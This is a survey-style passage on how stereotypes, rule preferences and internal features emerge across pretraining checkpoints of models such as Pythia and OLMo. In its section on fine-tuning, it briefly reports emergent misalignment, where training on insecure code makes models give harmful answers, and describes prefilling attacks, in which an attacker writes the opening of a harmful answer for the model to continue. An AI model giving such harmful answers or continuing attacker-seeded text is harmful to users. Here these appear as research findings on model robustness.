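Researchers can compare the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences even before the model has been trained. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to trace social stereotypes. One pair contrasts a sentence that describes Italy as full of "lazy" people with one that describes it as full of "diligent" people. The score is the share of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, after adjusting for length in bytes.

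A neutral model should score 0.5, but the untrained OLMo 2 1B scored 0.21 on religion and 0.57 on gender. It can't have learned either preference. An untrained network gives every token a roughly similar probability, so it probably tends to favour the sentence with fewer tokens per byte. Early in training, models also rely heavily on word frequency, so they may favour a sentence merely because its words are common.

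In *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition*, Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities of endings such as "books" and "book" after "I love". They included the full stop because "I love book" could be the start of a correct sentence, such as "I love book clubs." Like Yang and colleagues' grammatical pairs, even well-designed pairs don't test how the model would generalize from new examples.

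Ambiguous prompts can test a checkpoint's bias, but only if the model can already learn from examples in a prompt. Wen, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training*, gave models a few arithmetic problems whose answers happened to be 1, 2 and 3, followed by 68 − 60. A model that continues the sequence answers 4, while one that subtracts answers 8. An early checkpoint that answers 4 may prefer the sequence, or it may be unable to subtract. A later switch to 8 could therefore mean that the model has learned to subtract rather than that its preference has changed.

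The answer format can also hide a bias. In Yahia and colleagues' multiple-choice test, OLMo 2 1B and 7B strongly favoured particular answer letters. The stereotyped answers were spread evenly across the letters, so the models' bias scores were close to zero even when tests with sentence pairs showed a bias. Wen and colleagues mostly avoided this problem by comparing the probabilities of the possible answers directly.

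Fine-tuning requires less of a checkpoint than prompting does, because it can teach the task and its format. In *Amuro & Char*, Sun and Dredze (2024) fine-tuned checkpoints of OLMo-1B on several tasks, including judging whether one sentence follows from another. On that task, the model's performance with examples in the prompt never improved during pretraining, but later checkpoints did better than earlier ones after fine-tuning, so a study that used only prompts would have missed this progress.

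But fine-tuning may teach an early checkpoint a feature it hadn't learned in pretraining. At step 0, fine-tuning amounts to training from scratch, so the result depends on how quickly the network can learn each feature from the fine-tuning data. Sun and Dredze gave every checkpoint the same number of passes through the data and caution that some may need more than others. A bias may therefore seem to grow across checkpoints only because the early ones hadn't finished learning the task. Training each checkpoint until it fits the ambiguous examples equally well would help, though it might change the weights of early checkpoints more.

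Because probes need only a model's activations, they can detect a feature before it shows in the model's output. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that probes on Pythia-6.9B could tell whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural almost without error by step 512, when the model itself still chose between the singular and plural verb at chance. One reason for this gap is that the readout, the final matrix that turns activations into a score for each token, is also still being trained. After "The keys to the cabinet", Pythia-1B at step 1,000 gives "is" a higher score than "are", but applying the finished model's readout to the same activations gives "are" the higher score.

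Swapping the finished model's readout into an early checkpoint gives weaker evidence than the gap between probe and output. Across many test sentences, the swap raised accuracy from 80% to 92.5%, but accuracy fell to 57% after He and colleagues rotated the finished readout to align with the early one. Still, when a preference appears in a model's output may partly depend on when the readout becomes able to express it. Probes can date a preference too early, because a feature may become readable long before the model prefers it.

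### Controls at every checkpoint

Warstadt and colleagues used control tasks for both features on finished models, and these controls are even more important for a series of checkpoints. Van der Wal and colleagues trained probes for sentiment and topic, among other properties, and found that most of the improvement came between steps 1,000 and 10,000, or about 2 to 20 billion tokens. Before that, a test of sentiment against topic on these models would probably measure what they can represent more than which feature they are biased toward.

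Researchers can use an ordinary task, in which the examples clearly support one rule, to check whether a change in the ambiguous test reflects a general loss of ability. Wen and colleagues included ten common datasets, on which performance stayed stable while answers to their other prompts varied widely. They also tested neighbouring checkpoints, because a model can stop following a rule at one checkpoint and return to it at the next. Comparing neighbours can also reveal faulty checkpoints. Yahia and colleagues excluded three early checkpoints of OLMo 2 13B that performed like an untrained model even though the checkpoints around them did not.

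The untrained network is the baseline for both preferences and probes. He and colleagues compared their probes with probes trained on the untrained network's activations, on the words of the prompt alone, and on random numbers. If a probe trained on the words alone succeeds, the success of a probe trained on the activations is not evidence that the network has learned anything.

The learning rate, which sets the size of each weight update, also affects the timing. In Pythia it rises until step 1,430 and then falls. Van der Wal and colleagues found that the models' representations changed fastest near that peak and more slowly as the rate fell. A bias may therefore stabilize because the updates have become small, even though the model still has more to learn about the feature. In small models with 31 million parameters, He and colleagues found that halving the warm-up, the period when the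 rate rises, did not measurably change when the readout developed. Raising the readout's own learning rate made it develop earlier and closed the gap between probe and output sooner. They trained only one model per setting, but the result suggests that when a bias develops can depend on how the model is trained as well as on the text.

### How much the seed matters

PolyPythias shows how reliable a result from a single run is. Average accuracy was similar across seeds except in two of the 50 runs, both 410M models whose training loss had suddenly spiked. Individual answers varied more. Agreement between seeds, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000 and then settled near 0.5. Van der Wal and colleagues suspect that the early peak arose because all the models began with the same wrong answers. So two runs with the same average score can differ on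 many individual questions, and high agreement at an early checkpoint doesn't show that the models have learned the same thing.

Yahia and colleagues measured stereotypes in the ten 410M runs. The overall scores had standard deviations of 1.2 and 0.8 percentage points on their two tests, but the scores for stereotypes about physical appearance spanned 19 points. Only 72 sentence pairs cover this category. The percentage of heads in ten sets of 72 coin tosses would typically span about 18 points, so the small number of pairs may explain much of the apparent seed effect. A study of feature bias needs enough test items per feature as well as several seeds.

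In PolyPythias, the seed changes both the starting weights and the composition of the training batches. Comparing runs can therefore show how much they differ, but not whether the weights or the batches caused the difference.

### When a bias counts as acquired

Yahia and colleagues define acquisition as the span in which a score rises most sharply. For stereotypes in OLMo 2 1B, this span fell within the first 130,000 steps, or about 7% of pretraining. Another group, He and colleagues, instead looks for the first lasting departure from the untrained network. For probes, they require accuracy to be at least 55%, and at least 5 points above its value at step 0, for three checkpoints in a row.

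The two definitions can give very different dates. Suppose that a model follows sentiment rather than topic in the following shares of a disambiguating test:

| Step | 0 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follows sentiment | 50% | 57% | 51% | 56% | 58% | 60% | 82% | 85% |

The rise at step 1,000 doesn't last, so the first lasting departure is at step 4,000. The sharpest rise between neighbouring checkpoints is 22 points, between steps 16,000 and 32,000. Per training step, however, the first rise is the sharpest, at 7 points in 1,000 steps. A definition based on the sharpest rise must therefore specify whether the rise is measured per step or per doubling of steps.

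The lasting-departure rule also needs adjusting for preferences. Its 55% minimum makes sense for a probe, which should start near 50%, but a preference score can start anywhere. Over the first 22,000 steps of OLMo 2 1B's early run, the religion score rose from 0.21 to about 0.4. Under the rule, this would not count as acquisition, although the score nearly doubled. For preferences, a better criterion would be a lasting change from step 0 in either direction.

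### Crossing architectures with corpora

Knowing exactly when a bias appears isn't enough to know its source. An experiment could separate the effects of architecture and corpus by training two architectures, such as a transformer and Mamba, on each of two corpora, such as web text and books, with the same tokenizer, number of tokens and learning-rate schedule. The table gives made-up results for the bias between sentiment and topic, as log-odds in favour of sentiment.

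| What matters | Transformer, web | Transformer, books | Mamba, web | Mamba, books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corpus only | 2 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Architecture only | 2 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Both, independently | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Corpus, but only for transformers | 2 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| Neither difference | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The last row would not show that architecture and corpus are irrelevant, because the preference could still come from the shared training objective, the test passages, or a property common to web text and books. Fine-tuning the untrained networks on the same tasks would help narrow this down, but only for features they can learn without pretraining.

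Suppose the experiment covers 12 features and compares each with four others. That makes 24 pairs. Using both orientations of each pair gives 48 ambiguous tasks, and one control task per feature brings the total to 60. With three pretraining seeds for each of the four combinations and two fine-tuning seeds per task, the final checkpoints require 60 × 12 × 2 = 1,440 fine-tuning runs. Those runs are enough to distinguish the rows of the table. Adding the untrained networks doubles the number to 2,880.

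To find out when the biases appear as well, the experimenters could add eight intermediate checkpoints, tripling the amount of training text from each checkpoint to the next. The trained checkpoints would then run from 10 million to about 66 billion tokens. This would take 14,400 runs in total, about four times as many as in Warstadt and colleagues' study. If models trained on the two corpora shared a preference at first and then diverged between 1 and 3 billion tokens, that would show roughly when the difference in text began to matter. Testing neighbouring checkpoints would add more runs, so it would make sense only around such a change.

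Yahia and colleagues carried out one part of this design. They compared models with 1 billion parameters and the same architecture, trained on 25 different corpora, but they tested the final models for stereotypes rather than giving them ambiguous tasks. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) follows models from several families, including two 7B models from the LLM360 project, one trained mainly on code and the other on natural language. Comparing whole families cannot replace crossing the two factors, because families such as Pythia and OLMo 2 differ in architecture, tokenizer and training recipe as well as in their text, and a difference between them could come from any of these.

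## What models do at successive checkpoints

Next-word prediction is a simpler test than an ambiguous task, and researchers have used it to compare architectures trained on the same text. In *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025) trained transformers, Mamba models and RWKV models (a modern type of recurrent network) on the same web pages in the same order, with six seeds for each architecture. They also analysed public transformers, including Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, for a total of 1,418 checkpoints. From step 80 onwards, the probabilities that the three architectures gave to the same words correlated at 0.93 or higher.

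### From single words to longer phrases

Three simple quantities explain most of these probabilities: a word's frequency in the corpus, its n-gram probability, and its similarity in meaning to the words before it. The n-gram probability is how often the word follows the preceding n − 1 words.

Given "She poured the tea into the ...", a model based only on word frequency would predict "the" or "of", as it would anywhere. A bigram model, which uses one preceding word, might predict "first" or "same", because these often follow "the". A 5-gram model uses "the tea into the" and might predict "cup", which is also close in meaning to "tea" and "poured".

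Michaelov and colleagues collected about 78,000 words from sentences that did not occur in the models' training data. For each checkpoint, they fitted a regression that predicts the model's log-probability for a word $w$:

$$\log P_{\text{model}}(w) \approx a + b_1 \log P_{\text{frequency}}(w) + b_2 \log P_{\text{5-gram}}(w) + b_3\,\text{similarity}(w)$$

The coefficients changed in the same order in every model. At first $b_1$ rose sharply and $b_3$ rose with it, while $b_2$ stayed at zero or dipped slightly below. Then $b_1$ fell and $b_2$ rose. Finally, all three levelled off. When the experimenters correlated the models' predictions with phrases of each length separately, the correlation peaked first for single words, then for pairs, and so on up to five words.

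The regression fitted best when frequency had the most influence, explaining 86 to 98% of the variance, depending on the model. The fit then worsened, most, for the largest models, but the three quantities still explained at least half of the variance at the end of training. Frequency also kept some independent influence, as finished models gave common words more probability than expected from the 5-gram counts. This excess was larger in small models.

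The models went through the phases in the same order but at different times. Larger Pythia models reached them earlier than smaller ones, while the larger of two GPT-2 sizes reached them later. Models trained on web pages at about 0.5 million tokens per step generally needed fewer steps than Pythia models, which trained on 2 million per step, so the number of tokens does not explain the timing.

The order was the same across architectures and across two English corpora, so its cause is probably something the models share. Michaelov and colleagues suggest the training objective, but a general property of English text would also fit the results. The evidence on architecture is limited to small models, because the Mamba and RWKV networks had at most 169 million parameters and were trained on about 2 billion tokens.

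### Why simple statistics come first

The phases fit a broader theory, the distributional simplicity bias, which holds that networks learn simple statistics of their data before complex ones. *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity* (Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt, 2022) found this order in image classifiers. Early in training, the networks relied on means and covariances, such as the average brightness of each pixel and how pairs of pixels vary together. They used statistics that involve more pixels at once only later.

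Text has no brightness to average, but Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, proved that n-gram frequencies play the same role. Let $x_{i,a}$ be 1 if the token at position $i$ is $a$, and 0 otherwise. Then

$$E[x_{1,\text{the}}] = P(\text{"the" comes first}), \qquad E[x_{1,\text{the}}\,x_{2,\text{tea}}] = P(\text{the text begins "the tea"})$$

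If tokens are encoded as one-hot vectors, a token's frequency is a mean, and the frequency of a pair is the mean of a product, like a covariance. The frequencies of longer phrases are means of products with more terms. This gives an informal argument for why models learn the statistics of single tokens and short phrases first. A network's expected loss can be written as a sum of these statistics, each multiplied by a derivative of the loss. Near the start of training, the low-order terms should account for most of the sum, so fitting them first should reduce the loss most.

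A simplified transformer allows a more exact calculation. Gangavarapu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization*, study attention without its usual nonlinear step. Each attention head learns one feature, and the strongest feature comes first. While a head is starting to learn a feature of strength $\lambda$, its weight $v$ grows according to

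$$\tau\,\frac{dv}{dt} = \lambda^2 v^2, \qquad\text{so}\qquad t = \frac{\tau}{\lambda^2}\left(\frac{1}{v_0}-\frac{1}{v}\right)$$

where $v_0$ is the starting weight and $\tau$ sets the time scale. A feature that is twice as strong needs only a quarter of the time. The growth also looks sudden. If the weight starts at 0.01, about half of the time it takes to reach 0.5 goes into growing from 0.01 to 0.02, and only 8% into growing from 0.1 to 0.5. A new ability can therefore appear abruptly even though the optimizer has been making steady progress towards it.

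The order in which models learn features is not entirely fixed. An optimizer designed to find flat regions of the loss spread learning more evenly across features, and repeating the examples that models usually learn late had a similar effect. Gangavarapu and colleagues report that this repetition improved accuracy by up to 18% in relative terms after fine-tuning on mathematics.

To test the theory on language models, Belrose and colleagues generated nonsense text that matched Pythia's corpus only in the frequencies of single tokens or token pairs. The Pythia models got better at predicting this text until they reached a first peak between steps 64 and 256, after roughly 130 to 540 million tokens. Their predictions then got worse until about step 1,000, presumably because the models had begun to expect patterns that the nonsense lacks. The predictions later improved again and passed the first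 peak, especially in the larger models. By then, the models could probably infer from the start of a nonsense text what the rest would be like, since the 12-billion-parameter model predicted later tokens better than earlier ones.

This last result seems to conflict with the regression study, in which larger models moved further away from the statistics of single words and word pairs. But that study used natural sentences. A large model may keep the simple statistics available and rely on them only when the text makes them useful.

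*A distributional simplicity bias in the learning dynamics of transformers* (2024) supports the same order with a different method. It compares transformers' behaviour on versions of a Wikipedia corpus that preserve only interactions among a limited number of tokens, and finds that transformers learn interactions among few tokens before interactions among many.

The theory may still be wrong about the cause. *Position* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) raises the possibility that networks favour frequent patterns, which merely tend to be simple. A standard copyright notice could help separate the two explanations because it is long but very common. If models learned it before much rarer word pairs, frequency would be the better explanation.

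Either version would make it plausible that a model prefers a surface feature, such as the presence of "the", before it prefers a linguistic one, such as the form of the main verb. A single word reveals the surface feature, while the linguistic one depends on how the words fit together. The RoBERTa models that Warstadt and colleagues pretrained on different amounts of text fit this order, but the timing does not match. Even the models pretrained on a billion words mostly preferred surface features, whereas Pythia's predictions had begun to move beyond word pairs well before a billion words. None of the n-gram studies gave its checkpoints labels that fit both rules, so they cannot show when a preference between two rules changes.

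### When stereotypes appear

Social stereotypes in a language model depend partly on which words occur together, so they should also appear early. Yahia and colleagues tested this on more than 780 checkpoints from several models, mainly by comparing the probabilities of the two sentences in pairs such as the one about "lazy" and "diligent" people in Italy. The table shows how often OLMo 2 1B gave the stereotyped sentence a higher probability in one of their two sets of pairs.

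| Step | Share of pretraining | Stereotyped sentence preferred |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 46.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.5% | 54.9% |
| 130,000 | 6.8% | 58.1% |
| 1,050,000 | 55% | 61.1% |
| 1,907,359 | 100% | 59.7% |

Yahia and colleagues date the acquisition of the bias to the first 130,000 steps, but nearly two-thirds of the total rise in the score took place in the first 0.5% of pretraining. After step 130,000 the score stayed between 57.4 and 61.1%, and it changed little in midtraining.

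The average combines preferences that varied widely by topic. At the end of pretraining, the model chose the stereotyped sentence in 75% of pairs about disability and 71% of pairs about social class or occupation, but in 43% of pairs about religion, where it still favoured the opposite of the stereotype.

To find out whether the corpus could explain these preferences, they counted how often the words in each pair occur within 40 words of each other. Their measure is pointwise mutual information:

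$$\text{PMI}(u,v) = \log_2 \frac{P(u,v)}{P(u)\,P(v)}$$

If "lazy" occurs near "Italy" twice as often as it would by chance, and "diligent" half as often, the base-2 logarithms of these ratios are 1 and −1. The difference of 2 measures how strongly the corpus favours the stereotype. In the untrained network, this difference was unrelated to the model's preference. From step 2,000 onwards (about 4 billion tokens), the two had a consistently significant positive correlation in both OLMo 2 1B and Pythia 1B. The analysis controlled for word frequency and sentence length, the most obvious alternative explanations.

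The tendency of two words to occur near each other is a simple statistic, so its early influence fits the theory. The correlation does not show that these word pairs caused the preference, because a text that repeats a stereotype usually expresses it in other ways too. Over the first ten checkpoints, the stereotype score also had a correlation of 0.96 with the model's ability to predict the last word of a passage, but almost any two quantities that rise early and then level off would correlate. As *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes, the strongest evidence would come from changing the training data, which researchers rarely do at a realistic scale because of the cost.

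In all ten seeds of the 410-million-parameter Pythia, scores rose rapidly early in training and changed little afterwards. They ended between 48.8% and 52.8% on the same set of pairs. The seed that scored closest to 50% on this set was not the closest on the other set, so a developer could not reliably reduce stereotypes by choosing among seeds.

The 25 data recipes produced a wider range, from 52.0 to 59.8%, in billion-parameter models trained on 100 billion tokens each. No simple rule connects the recipe to the result. Keeping only the top tenth of documents ranked by a quality filter raised the score by 3.7 points for one corpus and lowered it by 1.9 points for another. Removing Reddit text brought gender scores closer to 50% on both sets of pairs but moved race scores in opposite directions.

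Some of these differences may be due to chance, because each recipe had only one seed. The standard deviation was 1.8 points across recipes and 1.2 across seeds of the smaller Pythia model. If seeds mattered as much for the larger models, they would account for almost half of the variance between recipes. The corpus could still matter even though the scores are fairly similar, because all 25 recipes consist largely of English web text, which probably contains many of the same stereotypes.

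### Sudden reversals

Wen and colleagues found much less stability when they used six kinds of test to study how OLMo 3 and Apertus respond to prompts that invite a shallow answer.

| Test | What comes before the question | Question | Shallow answer | Correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flipped labels | Good reviews labelled negative and bad ones positive | A good review | Positive | Negative |
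| Repeated answer | Algebra problems whose answer is always 83 | A problem whose answer is 16 | 83 | 16 |
| Successive answers | Arithmetic problems with the answers 1, 2, 3 and so on | 68 − 60 | The next number | 8 |
| Truth or plausibility | True claims that sound true and false claims that sound false | Whether a day on Mercury is longer than its year | False | True |
| Intuition | Nothing | The price of a ball, if a bat costs $1 more and both cost $1.10 | $0.10 | $0.05 |
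| Connected facts | About 100 facts about an unnamed historical figure | The name of the figure's doctor | None defined | The doctor's name |

When the labels in the prompt's examples are flipped, the correct answer follows the flipped labels. A model that relies on what it learned about "good" and "bad" in pretraining instead of the examples will call a favorable review positive. The examples contradict a strong prior, so the result depends on both the checkpoint's prior and how much weight it gives to each example.

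The clearest reversal came from the successive answers, which Wen and colleagues call "answer+1". OLMo 3 32B chose the correct result in 81% of cases after 2.17 trillion tokens, in 0% after 2.19 trillion and in 81.7% after 2.21 trillion. Guessing cannot explain a score of zero on 494 questions, so the model consistently preferred a wrong answer at the middle checkpoint.

Similar swings occurred in the other tests. After 2 trillion tokens, OLMo 3 32B could name one of the historical figures with around 90% accuracy, but on questions that required it to combine the name with further knowledge, its accuracy varied between 20% and 95% at neighbouring checkpoints. Smaller models often didn't switch at all. OLMo 3 7B stayed near 0% throughout pretraining when it had to count letters after a series of examples with the same answer.

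Wen and colleagues call this behaviour "mode-hopping", but a checkpoint doesn't seem to have one mode for all tasks. With flipped labels, scores on two sets of film reviews had a correlation of only 0.43 across checkpoints, and scores on sentiment tasks had almost no correlation with scores on topic tasks. Scores on paraphrases of the same reviews rose and fell together. Wen and colleagues suggest that two datasets can require the same concept but contain different shallow cues. For example, the reviews in one set are much longer, so they contain more words such as "happy" or "sad" that make the model more likely to give the usual label.

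### Which explanations remain

The same checkpoints gave stable results on ten ordinary datasets, so general measurement noise is unlikely. However, most of these datasets could not have revealed a change of strategy, because when the labels in a prompt are correct, following the examples and following the usual meaning of the words lead to the same answer. With flipped labels, the two strategies lead to different answers.

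The scoring method could also create an artificial jump. If the probability of the correct answer fell from 51% to 49%, the share of correct choices could collapse even though the model had hardly changed. So Wen and colleagues also compared the probabilities of the correct and shallow answers directly, and the swings remained. Too little training is also an unlikely cause, because the models were trained on 9 to 90 times as much text as a common rule recommends for their size.

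Another possible explanation for the swings between checkpoints is that the optimizer was bouncing around a good solution. A single further training step barely changed the answers, even with a very high learning rate, which rules out jitter from one step to the next. But the checkpoints on either side of a reversal are many steps apart, and the weights could drift gradually over that distance. Averaging the weights of five checkpoints, a better test of such drift, reduced the swings without removing them, so drift around a common solution may explain part of the effect.

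Their preferred explanation is that circuits (groups of components that carry out a particular computation) compete for a network's limited capacity. On this account, a network contains circuits for both shallow and general strategies, and the text in each stretch of pretraining may determine which ones prevail. Larger models have room for more circuits, which would explain why they answer correctly more often after the same number of tokens. But larger models also use more computation per token, and they had no advantage when the experimenters compared models at equal computation, so size by itself may matter less than the account suggests.

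An experiment on the training text provides better support for the second half of the account. Researchers continued training an intermediate checkpoint of OLMo 3 on text from stretches of pretraining that had moved the model either towards the shallow answer or towards the correct one. Each selection stabilized the model in the expected direction, while randomly chosen text produced the usual swings.

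The experiment covered only "answer+1" and started from one checkpoint, and nobody has identified the competing circuits. OLMo 3's pretraining text was in random order, so one stretch should closely resemble the next. If the text determines the outcome, the model must be very sensitive to small accidental differences. The text is a less puzzling cause for Apertus, whose data mixture changed during pretraining. The original post of May 2026 described the two strategies as "distinct algorithms implemented by distinct circuits". The abstract of the September paper omits that phrase and says only that the data may determine which circuits prevail.

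### Effects on fine-tuning

The reversals also occur with fine-tuning. Wen and colleagues fine-tuned successive checkpoints on the distances between known cities and an unnamed one, then asked which city it was. They did the same with examples of an unnamed Python function. The ability to name the city or function varied sharply between checkpoints.

Researchers fine-tuned models at different checkpoints on insecure code, which can make a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions, a phenomenon called emergent misalignment. The fine-tuning made harmful answers more likely at some checkpoints and slightly less likely at others, so a study of a single checkpoint could have found either effect.

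The prompt tests helped to predict such results. The experimenters chose two checkpoints of OLMo 3 32B, one at 4.5 trillion tokens that did well on the tests and one at 4.9 trillion that did poorly. After fine-tuning on mathematics, the earlier checkpoint scored 36.3% on GPQA, a test of graduate-level science questions, and the later one scored 29.8%. After general fine-tuning with some safety examples, the earlier checkpoint resisted 53% of prefilling attacks and the later one resisted 21%. In these attacks, an attacker writes the start of a harmful answer for the model to continue.

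The checkpoint at 4.5 trillion tokens also did better than several nearby checkpoints and than the final checkpoints of pretraining and midtraining. More training improved performance on the tasks used for fine-tuning, but not on these tasks, which were less similar to them. Two checkpoints chosen for their extreme results cannot show how reliable such predictions are in general, and the low correlation between datasets suggests that clear candidates may be rare.

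### Do simpler solutions generalize better?

Many researchers believe that a network with a simpler solution will do better on new kinds of examples. Wen and colleagues tested this by comparing several measures of complexity with the models' answers at different checkpoints. One measure, effective rank, estimates how many directions a model's activations use:

$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

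Here $p_i$ is the share of the total variation along direction $i$. Activations that vary equally in four directions have an effective rank of 4. If 97% of the variation lies along one direction and 1% along each of three others, the effective rank is about 1.2. If simpler solutions generalize better, a lower rank should go with more correct answers.

The results did not follow this pattern. In some layers, higher rank correlated with better answers, and even within one layer, checkpoints that generalized well could have a high or a low rank. Averaged over 14 datasets, the best correlations for the various measures were between 0.35 and 0.56. These figures were inflated because the experimenters picked the best layer for each dataset. Random numbers treated the same way reached 0.4.

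The May post presented this as falsifying the belief, while the September version says only that no single measure of complexity captures generalization. The weaker conclusion is better supported, because a solution could be simple in a way that the rank of its activations does not reflect. The result is also consistent with the distributional simplicity bias, which concerns the order in which networks learn statistics and does not predict that the simplest solution will work best.

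### Many separate preferences or one shared choice

The stereotype study found a bias that appears early and then barely changes, but the reversals continue after trillions of tokens. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because a stereotype score combines many separate preferences, while every question in an "answer+1" test depends on the same choice between two strategies.

The stereotype score for OLMo 2 1B covers 1,677 sentence pairs, and changes of preference in opposite directions cancel out. Late in pretraining, the score typically changed by about one percentage point, or 17 pairs, between the checkpoints tested. If about 300 pairs (18%) switched each time, independently and in random directions, the net change would be about that size, since the square root of 300 is about 17. Yahia and colleagues do not report how many pairs switched, so this calculation shows only that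 the score can stay fairly stable while many individual preferences change.

In the "answer+1" test, every question follows a list of examples with rising answers. If the model continues the list instead of doing the arithmetic, it gets almost all of the questions wrong at once, so the 494 questions provide little more information about its choice of strategy than a few would. Averaging over many different tasks would also hide such reversals, especially when the task scores are only weakly correlated. Biderman and colleagues describe a similar problem with training loss, where a smooth average can conceal sudden improvements in particular skills. The regression on 78,000 words is also an average and could conceal sudden changes in the same way.

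Differences in checkpoint spacing and model size may also contribute. The stereotype study tested late checkpoints of OLMo 2 1B about 190 billion tokens apart, whereas the drop to 0% in OLMo 3 32B lasted less than 40 billion. Testing at that spacing would miss a drop of that length about four times in five. If such drops were frequent, they would still have affected some of the roughly 20 late checkpoints, so sparse testing alone is not a convincing explanation. Model size is harder to rule out, because the reversals were clearest in OLMo 3 32B and the stereotype study included no model larger than 13 billion parameters. Running both kinds of test on the same checkpoints of OLMo 3 32B, and counting how many sentence pairs switch, would show whether the tests or the models account for the difference.

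A test of sentiment against topic is more like "answer+1" than like the stereotype score, because one rule determines the answer to every test example. Its result could therefore change abruptly between checkpoints even if the underlying log-odds moved only slightly, especially when the two features are about equally strong. A ranking based on hundreds of feature pairs might be much steadier. Measuring how many counterexamples it takes to change each preference would help distinguish a large change in a bias from a small one near the point where the model switches rules.

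## Changes inside the network during pretraining

Researchers have also tracked structures inside the network as they form and develop during pretraining. Their results can support three claims. The first is that a feature exists in the network, for example that its activations distinguish plural subjects from singular ones. The second is that the model uses the feature, so removing it changes the verb the model predicts. The third is that a learner built on the model, such as a fine-tuned classifier, will rely on this feature more than another. Only the third claim concerns feature bias, and few of these studies test it directly.

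### One dictionary for many checkpoints

A sparse autoencoder learns a dictionary of directions, called features, and rebuilds each of a model's activation vectors from a small number of them. Training a separate autoencoder on each checkpoint produces dictionaries whose entries are in different orders and only partly correspond. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, avoided this problem with a crosscoder, which learns one dictionary for many checkpoints.

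For each token $x$, the crosscoder takes the activations $a_t(x)$ from every checkpoint $t$ and computes a single list of feature values $f(x)$, most of them zero. A separate decoder for each checkpoint then turns this shared list back into that checkpoint's activations:

$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_t E_t\,a_t(x) + b\Big), \qquad \hat a_t(x) = \sum_i f_i(x)\,\mathbf{d}_{i,t} + \mathbf{c}_t$$

The function $\sigma$ sets small values to zero, and $\mathbf{d}_{i,t}$ is the direction of feature $i$ at checkpoint $t$. The length of $\mathbf{d}_{i,t}$ measures the feature's strength at that checkpoint. Suppose a plural-noun feature has the value 2 on the word "teachers", and its direction has lengths of 0.01, 0.4 and 1 at three successive checkpoints. The feature then adds vectors of length 0.02, 0.8 and 2 to the reconstructed activations. Training penalizes these contributions, so the length shrinks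 almost to zero at checkpoints where the feature doesn't help the reconstruction.

To check that the length of a feature's direction is a good measure of its strength, Ge and colleagues trained probes at each checkpoint to detect when the feature was active. The probes' errors had an average correlation of −0.87 with the lengths, so features with longer directions tended to be easier to detect. This supports the claim that a feature exists at a checkpoint, but not that the model uses it.

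### When features form

Ge and colleagues applied the method to one middle layer each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-6.9B, using 32 checkpoints. Some features were already present in the untrained network. They weakened suddenly around step 128, recovered and then gradually faded. Most of the others began to form around step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens or 0.7% of pretraining. Feature directions also turned by almost 90 degrees around this step, then rotated slowly. Most features that had formed lasted through more than 60% of the checkpoints.

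More complex features tended to peak later. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the complexity of 100 features from 1 (a single word) to 5 (a rich theme across varied contexts), and the ratings had a correlation of 0.31 with peak time. Complexity therefore accounts for only about a tenth of the variance in timing. In Pythia-6.9B, features that respond to the previous token appeared mostly between steps 1,000 and 5,000, while those that depend on the wider context appeared mostly between steps 10,000 and 100,000.

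Ge and colleagues divide pretraining into a statistical learning phase and a feature learning phase. In the first, the model's predictions rapidly approach the frequencies of single tokens and token pairs, consistent with the behavioural phases described earlier, and the loss approaches the lowest value achievable from these frequencies alone. In the second, new features form and together take up more of the activation space, eventually about 70% of its dimensions in Pythia-160M.

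The turning point near step 1,000 may depend on Pythia's training schedule. He et al. fitted a crosscoder to the rows of the readout matrix instead of to activations, and found that Pythia's readout reorganized most between steps 512 and 1,600. By step 1,000, probes on the readout rows of Pythia-160M could identify all 35 of the word categories tested, such as nouns for animals. In OLMo 2 7B, reorganization peaked at a similar fraction of training, but the peak was not clearly distinguishable from chance.

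The choice of checkpoints also affects which features a crosscoder finds. In He and colleagues' analysis of Pythia-1B, 24% of the readout features faded early. When they left out the checkpoints before step 256, 0.02% did. All checkpoints also share the same list of feature values, so if a feature gradually comes to respond to more words, this may appear in the crosscoder as one feature fading and another growing.

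*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) compares checkpoints in pairs and triplets, and finds that features shift from detecting particular tokens to detecting more abstract groups, such as nouns formed from verbs. The shift continues after accuracy on the task has levelled off, so a model's outputs can stay the same while the features that produce them change. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) report that features for specific concepts emerge at identifiable points in training and at certain model sizes. These changes could matter for fine-tuning, which starts from the model's existing features, but neither study tests this by training a new learner on an ambiguous task.

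### From existing features to features the model uses

To find out which features Pythia-160M uses, Ge and colleagues gave it phrases such as "The teachers near the desk", followed by "are" or "is". They estimated each feature's contribution by multiplying its value by the effect of a small change in that value on the model's preference for "are". They then removed either the features with the largest contributions or all the others.

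Removing a few dozen features disrupted performance, and keeping a similar number was enough to restore most of it. Features for plural nouns appeared first. Features that recognize an interrupting phrase such as "near the desk" came later, and different ones dominated at different checkpoints. The tests gave similar results for repeating a sequence and for working out which of two named people received an object. These results are good evidence that the model uses these features for these tasks, which were simple enough for a small model.

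Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, show that a model's predictions can depend on only a small part of what its activations contain. They split the activations of seven models into components and searched for small selections that would preserve either the activations themselves or the model's predictions. Preserving the activations typically took 73.0% of the available components, while preserving the predictions took only 6.6%. The smaller selection reproduced hardly any of the variation in the activations but lowered prediction accuracy by just 0.8 percentage points.

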